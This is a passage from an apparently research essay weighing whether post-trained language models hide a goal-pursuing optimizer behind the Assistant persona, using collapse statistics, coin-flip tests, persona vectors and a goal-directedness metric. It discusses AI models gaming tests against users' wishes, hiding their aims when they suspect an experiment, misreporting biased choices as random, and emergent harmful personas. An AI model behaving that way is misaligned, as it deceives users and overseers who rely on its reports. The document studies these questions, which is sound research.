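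The model's flexibility in reaching a wedding is better evidence, because a crude habit of inserting the word "wedding" wouldn't produce a smooth transition from a detective story. But pretrained models can already connect one event to another in a story. A model could use this ability to reach a wedding if training had made it assign near-certain probability to being in the kind of story that ends in one. The model in janus's report once ended a story abruptly and started a new one about a wedding, and the same reader of the report interpreted this as another way for a simulator to return to the kind of text it gives high probability.

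OpenAI tried only fiction prompts. If the model had also turned computer code and business letters towards weddings, that would be better evidence for a goal that applied across contexts.

### Which details would carry evidence

The table compares several observations. Each row starts from a 20 percent probability of an optimizer. All the figures are rough guesses, meant only to show how much each observation might matter.

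| Observation | Probability if optimizer | Probability if persona | Probability of optimizer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply per training prompt | 95% | 90% | 21% |
| Collapse among equally rewarded outputs | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| One ending for many prompts, reached by different routes | 60% | 40% | 27% |
| One answer even when the prompt asks for a 70/30 mix | 60% | 85% | 15% |
| Collapse in a feature that earned no reward but serves one aim in many contexts | 30% | 5% | 60% |

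The results can't simply be combined, because the observations overlap.

The fourth row shows that collapse can be evidence against some kinds of optimizer. GPT-4o behaved this way in Jang and colleagues' test. A capable optimizer whose goal was to follow the user's instructions would have had a reason to vary its answers, but one whose goal was for each separate reply to score well might not, since a single A looks acceptable. The estimate therefore falls only to 15 percent.

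In a hypothetical case for the last row, developers reward a model only for code that passes tests, but afterwards it ends every reply with a question that keeps the user talking, whether the subject is code, travel or homework. The reference model rarely did this, and the reward never scored it. The objective doesn't explain this collapse, but a single aim would. The persona hypothesis still gets 5 percent because training might have strengthened a talkative character by accident. An outsider would also struggle to rule out that some stage of training had rewarded the habit.

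It matters that the feature earned no reward. Steiner expects RLHF to remove variation that affects the score, which suggests looking for models that are rigid where the reward differs and varied elsewhere. But the tilted distribution has the same property, so both hypotheses predict this pattern.

Steiner's contrast between RLHF and conditioning also depends on how strong the update is. *Take 13 RLHF bad conditioning good* limits the claim about RLHF to cases where the KL penalty is small. Conditioning on a high rating is a single Bayesian update, whereas RLHF with a small penalty acts like many such updates, so the two methods can leave very different amounts of variety even if both start from the same simulator.

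### An objective can work by building an optimizer

Reward maximization predicts collapse whether or not a unified optimizer has formed, so collapse is not evidence for or against one.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model contains a unified optimizer, and believes that only 30 percent of models without one would collapse. Seeing collapse raises their estimate to 44 percent. They then learn that the objective produces collapse in 90 percent of models without an optimizer, and their estimate falls to 21 percent. This removes almost all of the increase but doesn't lower the estimate below its starting point.

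The objective and an optimizer can both be causes of the same collapse, because reward maximization might first produce an optimizer, which then picks the highest-scoring output. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes two ways this might happen.

One possibility is that training reuses the machinery a pretrained model already has for predicting people with goals. RLHF might begin by making the model predict what a very helpful agent would say. Since the reward depends only on helpful replies, training could then keep the part of that agent that optimizes and discard the rest.

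The other argument depends on simplicity. A model that predicts one particular kind of helpful character has to encode which kind, and that might take a lot of information. An agent with a basic goal that works out for itself what training rewards might be simpler to encode, and training might favour whatever is simpler. According to the paper, a conditioned predictor is more likely to survive if the result of training depends heavily on the starting point, because training starts from a predictor.

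These arguments affect our starting figure of 20 percent. Collapse doesn't help us choose between the arguments, because a predictor that survived training could collapse as completely as an agent that replaced it.

Conversely, the mathematics of the KL penalty is not evidence that a model is still a predictor. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests that if the Bayesian result of Korbak and colleagues holds in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to ensure that the conditioning hypothesis is true. But the result concerns only output probabilities, and a planner could match those exactly.

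## Evidence from other behaviour and from model internals

Collapse is weak evidence about whether an optimizer has formed, so better evidence has to come from behaviour that the reward never scored, or from inside the network. The predictions of the three views of the Assistant differ more there. If the network is a shoggoth with aims of its own, those aims should influence text that the Assistant isn't writing. If it is an operating system that runs characters, each speaker should act in character. A router only picks characters, so every reply should still read like some character's, and the router's influence should fade in situations unlike training.

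### A coin that favours harmless tasks

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user describes two tasks and says a coin flip will decide between them. In one version, heads meant working out the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the user reported the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The bias toward the preferred task appeared across 50 prompts that paired five tasks Claude prefers with five it avoids, with the preferred task on heads in half of the prompts. The pretrained model typically gave each outcome about 50 percent.

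Ordinary collapse can't explain this. If a model had collapsed onto "heads" and gave it 95 percent in every prompt, the preferred task would get 95 percent when assigned to heads and 5 percent when assigned to tails, which averages to 50 percent. The average differs from 50 percent only if the prediction depends on which task each side leads to.

The result is surprising because post-training trains the network on the Assistant's lines, and here the user is speaking. Marks and colleagues offer three explanations. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired preferences that match the Assistant's. On a "narrative" view, it has learned to predict stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have leaked into the network's predictions about other speakers, an effect they call persona leakage. They don't offer an explanation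 for the router view, which doesn't clearly predict the result. A router might favour users who want harmless things, but the choice of user shouldn't affect how a fair coin lands.

Other text outside the dialogue format looks much like a pretrained model's. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a bare request for a poem about cats, it treated the request as part of a data file and wrote the rest of the file. They count this against strong versions of the shoggoth view, although a shoggoth might have no interest in cat poems. There are exceptions, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changing the subject when given a document to continue that began as instructions for making anthrax. The looser operating system view can explain that as a content filter.

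*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) repeated the coin test on open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The score is the probability of the harmless outcome minus that of the harmful one, so a fair coin scores 0 and a coin that gives the harmless outcome 80% of the time scores 0.6. Pretrained models stayed near 0, with one mild exception. Among the chat models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.08 and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma scored 0.58. Larger models generally had a stronger bias, but not always. In one set of measurements, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen scored 0.66 and a 32-billion-parameter one 0.58, and one small Gemma model slightly favoured the harmful tasks.

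Two further results connect the coin's bias to the Assistant's character. Nguyen asked six models directly which task they would rather do. The more the Assistant disliked a harmful task, the more that task tended to bias the coin, with a correlation of 0.62 across the pooled models. Nguyen then tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give harmful replies in one domain, such as risky financial advice. The users in that training data made ordinary requests, so the data contained no evidence that users want harmful things. The bias still fell from 0.62 to about 0.11 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, and two of the three datasets pushed it below zero in the Llama model.

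Persona leakage predicts that the coin's behaviour will change with the Assistant's character. A shoggoth with deeper aims would have less reason to change, but fine-tuning might have altered its aims too. Nguyen concludes that the results can't distinguish leakage from a change in the predictor. The proposed next step is to train models into several distinct characters and check whether the coin's behaviour changes to match each one.

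A related bias affects the Assistant's own replies. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models had to choose at random between leisure activities for a user. All except Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at maximum reasoning effort leaned towards activities they preferred while presenting the choice as random. The bias measure fell to 0.14 when the models could call a tool that flipped a fair coin, compared with 0.53 when the tool gave the time. So a model's most frequent answer to a request for a random choice sometimes reflects a preference. This result is consistent with all three views, because the Assistant is the one choosing.

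### Characters inside the network

A network's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers can look for patterns in them that correspond to concepts. Such a pattern is called a feature, or a vector when it is a single direction. Researchers can test whether a pattern affects behaviour by adding it to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering.

Marks and colleagues describe work by Chen and colleagues on persona vectors for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding one of these vectors to a model's activations brings out the corresponding trait. Prompts and training data that encourage the trait also move the activations along the same vector, which suggests that prompting and training change the character in similar ways. According to *Story Imprinting* (2026), later work found related directions early in pretraining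 and showed that they still worked after post-training.

In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code may start saying that it wants to harm people. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls this effect. The same feature activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a type of character that the network could already represent.

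A sceptic could reply that the persona hypothesis would also have fitted the opposite result. Careless programmers write far more insecure code than malicious ones do, so training on it might have produced a careless Assistant. It is harder to dismiss a second finding, that training on essentially the same code no longer causes general misalignment if the prompt explicitly asks for insecure code. The request changes what the code implies about whoever wrote it.

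In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They then subtracted the average over the roles from the activations of the default Assistant. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, closely matches the direction along which the roles differ most.

To test whether post-training had created the axis, Lu and colleagues used it to steer two pretrained models as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". The completions shifted towards helpful people such as therapists and consultants, and fewer of them described a religious purpose. The axis therefore had a meaning before post-training, which added associations such as being an AI. In a pretrained Gemma model, the main differences between roles were also nearly identical to those in the chat version. The comparison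 is not fully independent, because Lu and colleagues fed the pretrained model replies that the chat version had written.

Chat models were only weakly tied to their default character, the Assistant. They stayed close to it in conversations about coding but drifted away in conversations about users' emotional problems or the nature of AI. A model can therefore give almost the same reply to every request to write a particular function and still become a different character in another kind of conversation. This weakens the case that one system is pursuing one goal everywhere, although a router that switched characters to suit the conversation would also produce this drift.

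When Lu and colleagues steered the models strongly away from the Assistant, Qwen often invented a human life for itself, and Llama and Gemma became mystical and theatrical. This may not show what, if anything, underlies the Assistant, because the researchers built the axis from role-playing, and steering along it may lead only to other roles.

Two other studies support the idea that the Assistant reuses material from pretraining. *Story Imprinting* reports that assistants fine-tuned on third-person stories pick up traits from human characters who resemble them, even though the stories never describe the Assistant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) finds that simple classifiers can detect emotions from the activations of pretrained and instruction-tuned models equally well.

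The operating system view predicts reuse, but reuse is weaker evidence against a shoggoth than it may seem. A shoggoth that played the Assistant would also need to represent the Assistant, and the simplest way would be to use the character features it already had. A router would use them too. Evidence that character features explain *all* of a model's goal-directed behaviour would count against the shoggoth and router views, but none of these studies tests for that.

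### Features that appear only after post-training

New goal-directed machinery should leave new features in the network. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) searched for such features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. It used a crosscoder, which learns one list of features for two models, here the pretrained and chat-tuned versions, and gives each feature a direction in each model. If a feature's direction in the pretrained model has zero length, the feature appears to be new.

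The original tool penalized long directions, so it could shrink a weak but real direction to zero. It could also miss a concept that the pretrained model expressed through a combination of others. Most of the features it classed as new had at least one of these problems. A corrected version found more features that really were specific to the chat model, including features for refusals, false information and personal questions to the model. Marks and colleagues put the share of such features at under 1 percent in this setting.

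The small share of new features is evidence that the network wasn't completely rebuilt, but it doesn't measure how much those features matter. In a list of 50,000 features, 1 percent would be 500, which is plenty for a router and perhaps enough for a goal. The strict operating system view predicts no new features, because on that view the network is still a pure predictor. The looser version allows for some, such as refusal. A shoggoth that formed during post-training would presumably need new features for its aims, but the known ones look more like parts of the Assistant's job.

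Marks and colleagues also warn that the search may be biased, because features from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that a network learns from scratch later. If so, researchers will find mostly reused features even in a network with many new ones. Gemma 2 2B is also a poor place to look for an optimizer, since it is a small chat model.

### Whether longer reinforcement learning changes the answer

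Game-playing programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero show that reinforcement learning can produce agency without characters, but they started from random weights. Post-training a language model starts from a pretrained model, and the disagreement is about how much that starting point matters after long training. Marks and colleagues consider two reasons to expect agency to stay with the persona. One is that post-training mostly draws out abilities the model already has. They cite work by Guo and colleagues in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes rare in pretraining data. They expect this reason to weaken as developers spend more on post-training.

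Their other reason is that training tends to reuse the mechanisms for simulating characters, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. This reuse should continue as long as a human-like character could plausibly do the tasks, but it might not if developers trained models to run hundreds of factories from raw sensor data. But later models will also have a ready-made AI character to build on, because text about today's assistants enters their pretraining data.

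The forelimb comparison also applies to the blurry case between the two hypotheses, in which long training reshapes the Assistant without creating a second agent behind it. A bat's wing has the same bones as an arm but is used for flight. If the reshaped Assistant pursued reward in every context, it would differ from a shoggoth only in its origin.

Marks and colleagues say their impression is that the persona selection model did not become a worse guide to assistants' behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

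Nguyen checks this more directly by running the coin test on successive versions of 32-billion-parameter OLMo models. In the Instruct series, the score was about 0.1 for the pretrained model, stayed flat through supervised fine-tuning, and rose to about 0.4 after direct preference optimization. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then left it unchanged in one prompt format and raised it somewhat in another. In the Think series, the score stayed near the pretrained value at every stage. Nguyen suggests that the bias comes from preference data about how an assistant should behave. The Think series instead used preference data about the quality of reasoning.

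These results also distinguish the coin bias from collapse. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think and Instruct versions of a smaller Olmo 3 model had both lost about two thirds of their variety. If the larger versions lost a similar amount, they are about equally collapsed but differ in whether the Assistant's preferences affect the user's lines.

Outcome-based training may still create new agency. A system that wanted to solve checkable problems would have no reason to care whether a user's coin led to a recipe or a crime, so a better test would let the coin decide between a problem with a checkable answer and an idle chat. Researchers could repeat this test at intervals through a long reinforcement-learning run. If the bias towards the checkable problem grew steadily and spread to text that didn't involve the Assistant, the operating system view would be hard to defend.

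### Scoring goal-directedness

Another approach is to measure how goal-directed a policy is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It compares two predictions of a system's actions, one assuming that the system pursues a certain goal and the other that it acts at random. For a single decision with *n* possible actions, the calculation has three steps.

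1. Choose a utility function *U*, which gives a number to each action *a* in each situation *s* according to how well it serves the goal.
2. For every level of competence *b*, write down the most random policy with that competence. This policy gives action *a* a probability proportional to exp(*b* *U*(*s*, *a*)). At *b* = 0 it chooses at random, and as *b* grows it settles on the best action.
3. Find the value of *b* that best predicts the real policy π, and compare it with random guessing:

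MEG = max over *b* of E[log π*_b*(*a* | *s*)] + log *n*,

where π*_b* is the policy from step 2 and E is an average over what the real policy does.

MacDermott and colleagues describe a mouse with cheese on its left half the time and on its right the other half. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 80 percent, and the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, the score is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two actions.

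The second mouse has lower entropy as well as a higher score, so we need to check whether lower entropy is enough on its own. It isn't when the goal is fixed in advance. A mouse that always goes left has zero entropy but finds the cheese only half the time. Its liking for cheese predicts its moves no better than a coin, and it scores 0. In general,

MEG ≤ log *n* − *H*(π),

with the entropy *H* in nats. Falling entropy raises this ceiling, but the score reaches it only if the policy has the form in step 2.

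The same is true when several answers are equally good. Suppose a model must name a prime number and can choose any of the eleven integers from 10 to 20. A policy that spreads its answers evenly over 11, 13, 17 and 19 has a score of log(11/4), or 1.01 nats, for the goal of being correct. A policy that always answers 17 has the same score, although its entropy is 2 bits lower, so the score for this goal doesn't measure collapse among correct answers.

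The answer changes if we look for the goal that gives the highest score. The mouse that always goes left then scores 0.69 for the goal of being on the left. If goals can refer to the outputs themselves, we can set *U* equal to log π, which predicts any policy perfectly. MEG then equals log *n* − *H*(π), so it rises exactly as fast as entropy falls. In Ansari's random-number test, instruction tuning would have raised gemma-3-4b's score from roughly 0.1 to 3.4 nats for the goal of saying 17, which is almost the maximum for thirty options. MacDermott and colleagues warn that every deterministic policy can score the maximum on its own actions, so scoring a language model on its own text would not tell us much.

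Using the training reward as the goal doesn't solve the problem. If the reference model gives every output the same probability, the tilted distribution has exactly the form in step 2, with *b* = 1/β. Lowering β automatically raises the score if some outputs earn more than others. The score depends only on behaviour, so a table of stored answers gets the same score as a planner that works them out.

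Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because goals have no natural level of detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its path through the maze fits all three. They think probing a network's internals for goals has the same difficulty. They are right that no experiment can rule out every finer version of a goal. But we can find out whether the mouse wants cheese or just goes left by putting the cheese on the right, and we don't need a complete description of its goal to do that.

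MacDermott and colleagues suggest a similar test for future work. A true goal should still predict behaviour after someone changes the situation, whereas a spurious one may fit only the original conditions.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal square in a small grid. When a locked door blocked the way, it collected the key and reached the goal in every run. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

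So the model mostly followed the goal but was still somewhat drawn to the key, an object that usually matters in games. If it had collected keys purely out of habit, the figure would have been much higher than 17 percent. A perfect optimizer would have ignored the key unless it lay on a shortest path.

Arghal and colleagues also decoded a rough map of the grid and some planned moves from the model's activations. The model's actions broadly agreed with this map. That is good evidence of planning within the task, but a simulated character trying to cross a maze would need a map too. Token probabilities can mislead studies of collapse, because after the model had reasoned, it gave its chosen move a probability close to 1, even though it might reason its way to a different move in another run. Arghal and colleagues therefore estimated the model's uncertainty from repeated runs instead.

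### A test for a collapsed model

We can build a similar test for a model that has collapsed. Suppose a company rewards a coding model when its programs pass a set of tests, and trains it until it writes only one program per task. Whenever a user asks for payments in date order, the model writes the same one-line alphabetical sort. This always worked in training because the dates began with the year, users wanted the oldest payment first, and the tests checked for that order.

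The experimenters then write the dates with the day first, so that the usual program puts them in the wrong order. In one version of the new task, the tests still match the user's request. In another, the user asks for the newest payment first, but a test file in the prompt requires the oldest first.

| Situation | Habit | Helpful programmer persona | Optimizer for test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
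| Year first, user and tests agree | Usual program | Usual program | Usual program |
| Day first, user and tests agree | Usual program, which fails | New program, oldest first | New program, oldest first |
| Day first, user wants newest first, tests expect oldest first | Usual program, which fails | New program, newest first | New program, oldest first |

The first situation, in which the model collapsed, can't distinguish the three hypotheses. The second can distinguish a habit from the other two. In the third, each hypothesis predicts a different program.

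The experiment needs some controls. The experimenters should ask directly for each of the new programs, because a model that can't write them will appear to be acting from habit. They should also reword the original task without changing the dates, to check whether unfamiliar wording alone changes the usual reply. And they need many different tasks, since a hundred samples from a near-deterministic policy on one task give little more information than a single sample.

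Suppose that in the third situation an optimizer would satisfy the tests 70 percent of the time and the user 20 percent of the time, because it might suspect an experiment and hide its aim. A persona, by assumption, would satisfy the tests 10 percent of the time and the user 80 percent. If the probability of an optimizer starts at 20 percent, as before, a program that satisfies the tests raises it to 64 percent, and one that satisfies the user lowers it to 6 percent. These figures are guesses, but either result would move the estimate much further than collapse did.

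A program that satisfies the tests might not come from a unified optimizer. Many conscientious programmers treat the tests as the authority on what a program should do, and the Assistant could be that kind of character. The experimenters would have to repeat the experiment outside coding, for example with an essay and a marking scheme that contradicts the user's request. They would also have to change the speaker, perhaps by asking for a story in which a stubborn engineer who despises tests enters a programming contest and writes the function.

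The operating system view predicts that the engineer will ignore the tests, except for a slight bias toward passing them if the Assistant's habits leak into other characters. A router might replace him with a more obedient character. His personality would then change along with his code, and this should happen less often in tasks unlike those in training. A shoggoth that wanted high scores could keep the engineer's voice and still write a program that passes, but only if it believed that someone would run the tests on a program in a story. Otherwise, the engineer would behave as the operating system view predicts.
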